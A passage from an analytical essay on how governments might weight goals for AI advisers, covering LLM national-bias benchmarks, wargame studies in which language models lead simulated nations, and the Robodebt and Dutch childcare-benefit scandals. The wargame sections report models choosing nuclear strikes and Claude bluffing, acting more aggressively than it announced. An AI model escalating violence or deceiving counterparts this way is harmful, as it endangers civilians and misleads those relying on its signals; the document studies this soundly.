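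The direction of a bias can also depend on what researchers ask about. GPT-4o ranked Indian and Nigerian lives above American ones, but *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) found that when five models set compensation for people's time, they more often undervalued time in Asia and South America, relative to national income. In Oceania, they set compensation above the level predicted by income for 64.5% of countries.

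### Testing for national bias

Testing a model for bias requires a standard for an unbiased answer. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) distinguishes two such standards, describing each country as it really is and treating all countries alike. The paper uses the first to test four models on 722 records from the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a resolution.

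Overall, the models were too favourable to the three Western members and too unfavourable to China and Russia. The clearest evidence comes from a test in which the models voted in a country's place on 66 draft resolutions that had failed. When voting as the three Western members, all four models were more supportive of the drafts than those countries had been. Results for China and Russia varied. GPT-4o-mini was far more hostile to the drafts than either country had been, while the other three models were slightly too supportive when voting as China.

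Two of the other tests are harder to interpret. The researchers asked the models which country was the most "uncooperative", then compared the answers with a ranking based on votes. That ranking often put China first for cooperation, partly because it penalised votes against a draft but not abstentions. If the ranking were based on other conduct, the models' answers might show no bias against China.

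In another test, the researchers falsely told the models that a veto had blocked a resolution and asked who was responsible. Choi and colleagues count any concentration of blame as bias, since nobody had vetoed these resolutions. But one of the countries that use the veto most could be a reasonable guess. Three models named Russia far more often than any other country, as the paper's summary says all of them did, but GPT-4o-mini named the United States about 60% of the time and Russia about 37%.

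Mazeika and colleagues were right that capable models can rank outcomes consistently and that these rankings can favour some nationalities over others. The evidence does not establish that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it gives even less support for that claim about language models in general. A government would have to test its own system on the task it will perform, and again whenever the developer updates the model.

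### What a foreign life should count for

Choi and colleagues could compare a simulated vote with a real one, but there is no record of how much a foreign life ought to count. Suppose a policy saves 100 citizens and costs 150 foreign lives. If a citizen counts for 1 and a foreigner for w, the policy scores

100 − 150w

and passes only if w is less than two thirds.

| Weight on a foreign life | Score | Result |
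|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Passes |
| 0.5 | 25 | Passes |
| 2/3 | 0 | Tie |
| 1 | −50 | Fails |
| 10 | −1,400 | Fails |

The last row uses GPT-4o's rate for Japanese and American lives as the weight. With that weight, an American ministry would reject the policy unless it saved more than 1,500 Americans. Much smaller errors can also change the decision. If a parliament chose a weight of 0.5 and a change of context multiplied it by 2.47, the weight would rise to about 1.24 and the ministry would reject the policy.

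On the impartial view, w is 1. Peter Singer gave the best-known defence of this view in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He argued that anyone who would wade into a pond to save a drowning child can't refuse comparable help to another child merely because that child is far away. Nationality looks just as irrelevant, since nobody chooses where to be born. But a rich government that applied this view to its whole budget would spend much of its health money abroad, where the same sum usually saves more lives, and its taxpayers could fairly object that it was neglecting them.

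Robert Goodin tried to answer that question without assuming that citizens matter more. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), he argued that special duties to compatriots are general duties, owed to everyone, that have been divided among states for convenience. If every swimmer on a beach rushes to help one drowning man, they get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Similarly, people are usually safer if each state looks after its own citizens than if every state tries to look after everybody. But when a person has no state, or one that can't protect them, the duty returns to everyone able to help. On this account, a ministry may normally leave foreigners to their own government, but 150 refugees with no government to turn to would count in full.

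The philosopher David Miller, who defends national loyalty, replied in *On Nationality* (1995) that if we divided responsibilities for convenience, we would hardly make Somalia responsible for Somalis and Sweden for Swedes, since Swedes need less help and Sweden can afford to give more. If we nevertheless owe more to our compatriots, he argued, it must be because sharing a nation matters in itself, much as belonging to a family does. This would allow a w below 1, although Miller accepts that every nation must respect foreigners' basic rights.

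Miller's objection is strong against anyone who uses Goodin to defend the present arrangement. Goodin can accept it and conclude that rich states should take on more, but his argument then justifies much less favouritism than most governments practise. Miller's appeal to shared nationality, by contrast, leaves the degree of favouritism open. It may explain why w should be below 1, but not whether it should be 0.9 or 0.1. His view also depends heavily on who belongs to the nation, which people can define as narrowly as Beard did.

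Goodin also pointed out that states sometimes treat foreigners better than citizens. A government may conscript its own people or take their land for a road, but it may not do this to people in another country. This matters for the policy above, because the ministry could let the 150 foreigners die by keeping medicine at home that would have saved them, or kill them by diverting a river and flooding a valley across the border. Goodin's argument can excuse keeping the medicine, provided the foreigners' own government can supply some, but it can't excuse the flood, just as a lifeguard's duty to one beach doesn't permit him to drown people on the next. Miller's basic rights would also rule out the flood.

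A single weight can't distinguish between killing foreigners and giving them less help. If a parliament sets w at 0.5 to favour citizens when sharing out medicine, the same formula will permit the flood. A government's AI would need a weight for deciding whom to help and a separate rule against killing foreigners.

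## Language models as national leaders in simulated crises

Before asking an AI system for advice about a war, a government would have to decide how much weight to give foreign lives and how much territory, reputation and risk to trade against them. In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models as military planners in a simulated conflict. With such uses in mind, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see what they would do.

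### Eight nations and fourteen days

In each simulation, a single model played eight nations, named after colours, that interacted for 14 days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks and disarmament to a full nuclear attack. It could send any number of messages and take up to three other actions a day. Another model then summarised the consequences, and the next day began from that summary. The researchers ran ten simulations with each of five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base) in each of three scenarios. One began just after an invasion, one just after a cyberattack, and one, which they called neutral, before anything had happened.

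The researchers scored actions by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, with 28 for other violence. Offsetting one nuclear strike therefore takes thirty de-escalating actions. Few people would object to that weighting, but it lets a few stray violent choices change the average score a lot.

All five models escalated at the outset, and none significantly reduced its escalation score over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26. The other models' averages also rose, though most of those increases could have been due to chance. In some individual runs, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that would have made these jumps predictable.

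GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the neutral world, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in about one action in 500, and GPT-4-Base in about one in 14. GPT-4-Base once explained a nuclear attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it." It had none of the training from human feedback that teaches commercial models to follow instructions and avoid harm, so its behavior is a poor guide to that of any model a ministry would buy.

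### The goals behind the escalation

All five models are now obsolete, but the study raises a good question about what the models were trying to achieve. Rivera and colleagues loosely modelled each nation on a real country and gave it a short history and some goals before the first day of the simulation. Some nations were "revisionist" countries "that want to change the current world order", and others wanted to preserve it.

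The neutral world was therefore not entirely neutral. A model playing a revisionist country would not have been following its instructions if it had spent two weeks on trade talks. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the goals "can be inherently conflicting", and they list as a limitation that they did not sufficiently examine models without such conflicts.

The goals probably explain some of the hostility between nations, but they can't explain the differences between models, because every model was given the same goals. In the neutral world, GPT-3.5 averaged a score of about 21 and Claude 2 about 5. The brief set the direction in which a revisionist nation should push but not what it should be willing to sacrifice, and each model decided that differently. Similarly, all the models built up their armed forces even though disarming improved a nation's political stability and its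 influence abroad. They apparently treated military strength as the measure of security.

In one run GPT-3.5, playing Red, planned an all-out nuclear strike on Purple, partly to remove the threat from Purple's nuclear weapons and partly to "establish Red's dominance in the region". Removing a threat is arguably a matter of national security, but dominance is a different aim. A government that wanted only security would have had to tell the model so.

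### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran a more elaborate test with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. State Alpha had better technology and more warheads, and State Beta had the larger army.

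On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced an intention, which Payne calls the signal, and chose an action, which could be quite different. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, meaning an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave the models a description of each step but not its assigned number.

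Separating signals from actions makes bluffing measurable. GPT-5.2 and Claude did roughly what they had announced on about three quarters of turns, and Gemini on half. Claude's signals were reliable when little was at stake, but in the middle of the escalation ladder, which covers nuclear threats and the first nuclear strikes, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than its signals. This worked well in a game that lasted 40 turns at most, but a foreign ministry that has to deal with the same neighbour for decades might think it would do too much damage to the country's credibility.

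At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller weapon for military targets, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. Claude used such weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally raising a nuclear move by up to three steps. In those two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and several tactical strikes in the other.

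No model chose a concession on any turn, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, the mildest of them a symbolic gesture of restraint. Nuclear threats and strikes made the other side de-escalate only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons once in six open-ended games and lost all those it played against other models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it used them in every game and won 75%. Claude won every open-ended game but a third of those with deadlines.

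Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories that came with them. In one scenario he told the models that "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another he told them that their government faced destruction and "all options must be considered". A model that launched a nuclear strike after reading such a prompt was arguably following instructions.

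The scenario about minerals is a better test. Two countries compete for rare-earth deposits, and whichever controls more territory after 15 turns gets the whole mining concession. GPT-5.2 played it twice, and both times it used tactical nuclear weapons and won. Hardly anyone would think a mining concession is worth a nuclear strike, but the briefing described failure as "total loss" and set no penalty for a nuclear strike.

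Payne assumed that a leader would pursue the security of the state, "though that's not made explicit in the code". The models supplied their own objectives. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that it wanted to "preserve alliance credibility while avoiding a conventional fight on the opponent's terms". In another, Claude accepted a high risk of escalation because the alternative "would end my personal legacy and the state's global dominance". The concern for a legacy came from Payne, who had listed it among the main concerns of Beta's leader. In that game, then, Claude was partly working for the politician rather than the country. The rules tracked territory and military strength, and civilians in either country did not count towards the result.

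### Advice to real countries

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) used short multiple-choice questions to test whether models treat real countries differently from one another, which games with invented countries can't show. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The team swapped countries into these scenarios to produce 66,473 questions, which it put to seven models.

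Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All the models also varied their advice by country. For the same crisis, they often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom.

One of the cooperation scenarios closely resembles the trade ministry's choice. A proposed agreement on cars would lower prices, but unions in one country fear it will send jobs abroad. The model can join "to achieve lower prices and production costs" or reject the deal "due to domestic political concerns". People who had not written the scenarios checked them for slanted language, but this pair of options still seems slanted. It presents cheaper cars as a benefit and the workers' livelihoods as a political nuisance, so the wording partly settles how to weigh one against the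 other.

Many of the same researchers later studied nuclear policy. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A language model could still shape the options those humans are given. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and tested eight newer models on them, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese systems.

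This benchmark has better controls than the earlier work. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the answers each time. In the escalation questions, models chose each answer position between 17% and 23% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance, so the order of the answers mattered little. Order mattered more in some arms control questions, where Llama picked the second of two answers 65% of the time. Specialists also checked for wording that might push a model towards one answer.

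Even with these controls, the answers were unstable, so a minister who asked only once would sometimes be acting on advice determined by chance. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. DeepSeek was the least consistent and Gemini the most, but Gemini also recommended nuclear strikes most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

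Threats were much more common than strikes. The share of answers that recommended a threat or a strike ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Some scenarios included two extra sentences, one describing a threat to the nation's survival and one mentioning that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. These additions raised the share by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

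The country asking for advice made a larger difference. Models recommended nuclear threats or strikes to North Korea 31% of the time, to Pakistan 20% and to the United States about 10%, the lowest figure. The earlier benchmark had found more aggressive advice for the United States, but it used different models and asked mainly about conventional force. Jensen and colleagues decline to call these differences bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. For example, Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. That is a fair point, but aligning the system with a country's existing doctrine is still a choice, and ministers may be consulting the system because they doubt the doctrine.

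Each model had the role of an adviser on nuclear decisions and had to give "a recommended action for a given political scenario", but the prompt included no national goal. In scenarios about whether a country without nuclear weapons should build them, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time, even when the country faced dangerous neighbours. That is probably good advice for the world, and perhaps for the country, but the government asking can't tell whose interests the advice is based on. Concern for the world doesn't explain why GLM and Gemini advised against cooperating with arms-control agreements about 70% of the time, so it is hard to find a single goal that explains both sets of answers.

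### What a security goal leaves open

Wolfers wanted anyone who recommends security to specify how much of it to seek and by what means. An instruction to "protect the national interest" leaves out both, and whether a country fights in a crisis can depend on them.

Suppose a neighbour's troops have occupied part of a border valley. An AI system compares a counterattack with a negotiated settlement and makes these forecasts:

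| | Counterattack | Negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the valley the country keeps | 90% | 40% |
| Credibility with allies, from 0 to 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Expected deaths in the valley | 2,000 | 100 |
| Chance of nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% |

Ministers now have to put these on one scale. Let each percentage point of the valley earn one point, and each point of credibility one more. Every 100 deaths cost one point. The last weight is the price of a one-percentage-point chance of nuclear war:

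| Price of a 1% chance of nuclear war | Counterattack | Negotiate | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 + 80 − 20 − 10 = 140 | 40 + 50 − 1 − 1 = 88 | Counterattack |
| 100 points | 90 + 80 − 20 − 100 = 50 | 40 + 50 − 1 − 10 = 79 | Negotiate |

Both systems have the same forecasts and protect the national interest. The recommendation changes when the weight on nuclear war passes about 68 points. At one point for every 100 deaths, that weight makes a nuclear war equivalent to about 680,000 deaths. A minister who expects such a war to kill several million people, and who thinks those deaths matter as much as the ones in the valley, should therefore negotiate. The first system's weight of 10 makes a nuclear war equivalent to only 100,000 deaths, which is hard to tell from the number because it looks sensible beside the other weights.

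The other rows involve similar choices. The deaths include the neighbour's soldiers, so the system needs a rule for how much their lives count relative to those of its own people. Credibility is even harder to value, because it matters mainly for its effect on future crises, and scholars disagree about whether backing down once makes a country less believable the next time. One of Payne's scenarios stipulates an answer that favours standing firm, since three allies have stated that any sign of weakness would make them reconsider their security commitments.

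Ministers could avoid weights by setting a ceiling on risk, such as refusing any option with more than a 0.5% chance of nuclear war. This would rule out the counterattack however valuable the valley was. But somebody has to choose the ceiling and estimate the chance of nuclear war, and there is almost no data for that estimate. A neighbour who learned about the ceiling could also exploit it by making every response look too dangerous. GPT-5.2's rivals did much the same in the open-ended games when they learned that they could safely escalate against it.

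### How far to trust the games

Payne's games directly rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force. Every game had to have a winner, and a large enough lead ended it. A threat to destroy the enemy's cities earned less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which increased the benefit of using one.

These rules affect how we judge the models as well as how they behaved. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for 40 turns. One side slowly lost ground, and neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne describes GPT-5.2's open-ended play as "pathologically passive" and contrary to its own strategic interests. That verdict is right if keeping territory matters more than avoiding nuclear war, but the citizens of both countries might well have preferred this game to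 any other in the tournament.

The prompts in the two benchmarks are also artificial, because a model can't ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private message to the other side. To see how much this mattered, Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of the nuclear questions with "None of the above" as an extra answer. Models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, so some of the apparent hostility to arms control came from the lack of a middle option. The escalation results look more robust, but they still come from models answering multiple-choice questions without the documents, tools and detailed instructions that a ministry's system would have.

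Rivera and colleagues reply that real military systems would also receive goals and background from the people who run them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks prompts are irrelevant. But the simulated rates of nuclear use still aren't forecasts, since a ministry would presumably write a different prompt.

People can escalate in wargames too, but the limited evidence mostly suggests that language models are more aggressive. Rivera and colleagues cite research in which people in similar games were more cautious than the models. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that this study found the models "significantly more aggressive", while Jensen and colleagues say only that models can be more aggressive. Neither Payne's tournament nor the two benchmarks included human players, so they don't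 show how a real cabinet would have handled the race for minerals.

No great power has used nuclear weapons in a crisis with another, but Payne notes that there have been only 80 years of such crises and that luck may have played a part, so history doesn't show whether human leaders would escalate less often than the models. Even if people escalated as often, voters could ask a president what she had been willing to risk and remove her if they disliked the answer.

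### Fifty words that reduce escalation

If a model's aggression depends on what its instructions leave out, adding to the instructions should change how aggressive it is. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, using the neutral scenario from the 2024 study and Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They added fewer than 50 words to the original prompt of about 1,800. In separate runs, they kept the original prompt and lowered the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. They ran each version ten times.

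| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to think about balancing its objectives against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.6 | 28% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.8 | 57% |
| Cut the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 4.0 | 38% |
| Cut the temperature to 0.01 | 3.3 | 48% |

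The request to think about de-escalation also reduced violent actions by more than 80% and nuclear strikes to zero, although the nations' histories and objectives stayed the same. This suggests that the original goals said almost nothing about how important it was to avoid war, and that a sentence or two was enough to specify this. The summary of research made little difference, as one would expect if the model lacked a priority rather than knowledge.

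Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, cut escalation nearly as much as the best prompt did, without changing the model's goal. So part of the original escalation probably came from randomness rather than from any goal. On a scale where a nuclear strike scores 60 and a peace offer −2, a model that sometimes picks actions at random will look aggressive. A ministry could fix that part by lowering the temperature, but doing so wouldn't determine how much the system values the border valley.

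Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model is thin evidence for that conclusion, and escalation still rose over the 14 days under every change they tried. They acknowledge that they couldn't measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. A country that gave up the whole valley on the first day would have scored very well for avoiding escalation. GPT-5.2's record in Payne's open-ended games suggests that a country can lose by showing restraint when the other side doesn't, so a lower escalation score is an improvement only if the government has decided how much it is prepared to lose.

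Defence officials could write that decision into the instructions by listing what the country would fight for, what it would give up to avoid a war and which actions it rules out. The experiment suggests that a few such sentences might matter more than the choice between two similar models. Elbaum and Panter recommend their method partly because it costs nothing and needs no technical training, but the same is true of making a system more aggressive. A staff officer could change the advice that reaches a president by adding or deleting fifty words in a prompt, without anyone in the legislature knowing.

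## A savings target that harmed citizens: Australia's Robodebt scheme

The wargames were simulations, but Australia gave an automated system a badly chosen goal, a savings target, and used it on its own citizens. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services billed about 433,000 people for social security payments that it wrongly claimed they owed back. The system, which became known as Robodebt, followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, and its central step was simple division. It still shows the harm a wrong goal can do at the scale of a state.

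### How averaging created debts

In Australia, a person's income support depends on what they earn each fortnight, so that someone who loses work gets help when they need it. When Robodebt operated, employers reported wages to the tax office as a total and didn't have to give a period more precise than the financial year. Robodebt divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period and compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had declared.

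Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and draws benefits for the other half. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (the real rules are more complicated).

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
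| Benefit received | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on real income | | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | | A$100 |

This person declared everything correctly and owes nothing, but averaging produces a false overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850. The department could add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to A$6,435. If the employer had entered only the six months the person worked, averaging would have given the right answer.

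These errors don't cancel out over many people, because people claim benefits mainly when they earn little. Averaging therefore moves income out of the fortnights when they worked and into the fortnights when they claimed. Students were especially exposed because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide, as an expert who advised the official inquiry explained in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation.

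The department knew before the launch that averaging raised the debts. *Operation Myrtleford* (National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026) reports that an internal analysis in December 2014 found an increase of 13.06%. A team that had to find savings could easily have welcomed that increase.

### The target and the burden of proof

In late 2014, the department had a backlog of 866,857 cases, from three tax years, where its records did not match the tax office's. Its staff could check only a small fraction of such cases each year, and they chose the ones most likely to reveal an overpayment. Mark Withnell, the manager responsible for this work, told a colleague that the savings from clearing the backlog would "likely approach $1b" over four years.

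The government adopted the scheme in its May 2015 budget, as the main part of a package expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, later examined this decision. According to its overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the savings estimate was flawed for two reasons: a mismatch between two records doesn't prove an overpayment, and the cases that staff had already checked had probably yielded most of the money.

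The savings also depended on using few staff. Under the old process, an officer looked at the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for pay records. Robodebt made recipients do this work. They had to go online and disprove the tax office's figure for periods up to about five years earlier. But the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had gone out of business. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online.

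In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people responded, and some of the rest had probably moved since they last claimed. When people didn't respond, the system averaged their income. Others logged on and confirmed the annual figure, which was often right, without being warned that the system would then spread it over fortnights in which they had earned nothing. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 76% of the people in the online scheme.

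Automation also meant each mistake affected far more people. Staff had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, but from September 2016 the department sent about 20,000 notices a week.

### Five years of warnings

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, had seen the problem from the start. On 7 November 2014, one of its policy officers wrote that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation and that he couldn't see how the government could defend such debts in a tribunal. A department lawyer agreed in December, in a shorter and more cautious opinion. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the scheme would require a change in the law. But the proposal that went to Cabinet the next month said the scheme needed no legislation. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the government would assess income as before.

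Investigators disagree about who was to blame for this reversal. The Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved thought the proposal had fundamentally changed. It also found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by telling the other department that the scheme wouldn't use averaging, but it cleared Morrison and three senior officials of corruption. It reasoned that Morrison's proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio and that ministers had to rely on their departments' assurances. The two commissions' findings about Morrison are partly compatible, because a minister can fail in his duty without being corrupt.

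The scheme's faults became public within months of its full launch. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers reported on plainly false debts, people who first heard of their debt from a collection agency, and the suicide of a young man. The country's main association of welfare charities wrote to the minister to explain why averaging gave wrong results. The government responded by attacking its critics. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, had abused his power by using information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

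Several institutions could have stopped Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, opened an inquiry in 2017. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, misled his office, conduct that the National Anti-Corruption Commission also judged corrupt. His report concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and for the next two years ministers cited it when people questioned the scheme.

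Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal, which ruled in a number of cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department recalculated the debt of the person who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so other recipients couldn't learn from them. In August 2018, an outside law firm sent the government a draft opinion that this use of averaging was not permissible, but officials never asked for a final version. When a recipient took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department tried to end the case by recalculating her debt to zero, which would have avoided a ruling.

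In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government stopped raising debts from averaged data alone in November, five years after the first written warning.

### What the scheme cost

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion and collected about A$751 million of it from some 381,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021). That judgment approved a first settlement of A$112 million, and the government also promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining claims. Some recipients had been overpaid, but the scheme could not reliably show how many or by how much.

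The Royal Commission uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers hadn't seen in 2021, and the claimants went back to court. On 23 June 2026, the court approved a second settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. People who repaid money they didn't owe can take a fixed A$1,750. People who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least what they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show some other loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The court expects the fixed payments by February 2027 and the others by the end of July 2028.

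TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reported that the inquiry linked Robodebt to at least three known suicides. Beach refers to "many documented cases" of deaths connected to these debts, and the new settlement covers people who became mentally ill after losing someone close to them in this way.

Claimants had to register for the second settlement, but not for the first, so the remedy for Robodebt, like the scheme itself, partly depended on people answering a notice. About 125,000 registered, according to SBS. One objector told the court that many of the people affected were vulnerable and unlikely to realise they had to register.

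The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it seems to include about A$1 billion in debts that the government never collected. Even without that billion, a scheme meant to save A$1.7 billion ended with the government refunding what it had collected and agreeing to pay up to A$660 million more.

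### A learning model in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare-benefit affair did involve machine learning. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud. The model had learned from earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that these officials were not told why the model had selected a case.

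The model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as one of its inputs. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, because the right to the benefit depended on lawful residence and the tax authority did not need nationality to assess risk. The regulator found that the tax authority had also broken the law by keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities long after it should have deleted them, and by using nationality when searching for organised fraud. Those records covered about 1.4 million people in 2018. In 2021, the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

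A model trained on past checks can also reinforce earlier choices about whom to check. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants both make mistakes in 10% of applications. If officials check half of one group and a tenth of the other, they will find about 50 mistakes in the first and 10 in the second. A model trained on those totals would rate the first group as five times as risky. Training on the share of checked applications that contained mistakes would avoid this particular error.

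Most victims were low-income families, and people with a migrant background were heavily overrepresented. A high score exposed a family to very harsh rules, though it did not itself create a debt. If parents couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the tax authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A family that received €10,000 and fell €300 short on its own share could owe the full €10,000. Many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

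The Dutch parliamentary committee report *Unprecedented Injustice*, published in December 2020, found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament for passing laws that left no room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for upholding the all-or-nothing rule for years. The government resigned in January 2021.

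Correction failed differently in the two countries. In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman, who had not been deceived into approving the practice, criticised the tax authority's treatment of a group of parents and recommended compensation. The same year Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's own legal advisers, wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. Dutch parents could also go to court, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court sided with the tax authority on the all-or-nothing rule. Australians with false debts had a good chance of winning an appeal if they could work out that they had grounds for one.

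### Three failures that need different remedies

Averaged income was a bad proxy for fortnightly income. More accurate data would have fixed this, and the department could legally require employers to provide pay records. But even with perfect records, the system could still have pursued people for small debts from years earlier without giving them a telephone number to call. The Royal Commission noted that nobody knows how many of the debts cost more to recover than they were worth.

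The goal was a separate problem, because it counted money coming into the treasury but not the harm to people who were wrongly billed. Suppose a department has 1,000 mismatched records and can either average incomes automatically or check each case with the employer. In this invented example, the people involved owe A$900,000 between them:

| | Average automatically | Check with employers |
|---|---|---|
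| Debts claimed | A$1,200,000 | A$900,000 |
| Of which false | A$300,000 | A$0 |
| Staff costs | A$10,000 | A$300,000 |
| **Score counting only the treasury** | **1,190,000** | **600,000** |
| **Score minus 1 for each false dollar** | **890,000** | **600,000** |
| **Score minus 3 for each false dollar** | **290,000** | **600,000** |

A department that counts only the effect on the treasury will choose averaging. It will make the same choice if it subtracts one dollar for every dollar of false debt, because that only accounts for the money it will have to refund. It will start checking only when it subtracts about two dollars for each dollar of false debt, which requires giving some weight to the distress of the person billed. The budget papers for Robodebt gave that distress no weight, so the official costing made a cheap and inaccurate method look better than a careful one.

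Even with a bad proxy and a narrow goal, Robodebt could have been a short-lived mistake if officials and ministers had not blocked correction. The theorem on incomplete objectives comes with the advice to revise the objective regularly, but that only works if the people in charge want to hear what is going wrong. Here they had promised the savings, and correcting the scheme would have meant admitting that it was unlawful. The Royal Commission thought that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017. It ran until November 2019, so for most of its life as a mass online system the main problem was resistance to correction rather than a misunderstanding of the proxy.

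### Was the problem law and politics?

Someone could reasonably object that Robodebt has little to do with specifying goals for machines. The Social Security Act already specified the right measure, actual fortnightly income. The software did what officials designed it to do, and those officials had read the warnings. On this view, Australia needed honest officials and better lawyers, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission largely agrees. It concluded that if the government had obtained competent independent legal advice, Cabinet would very probably not have approved the scheme without a change in the law, if at all.

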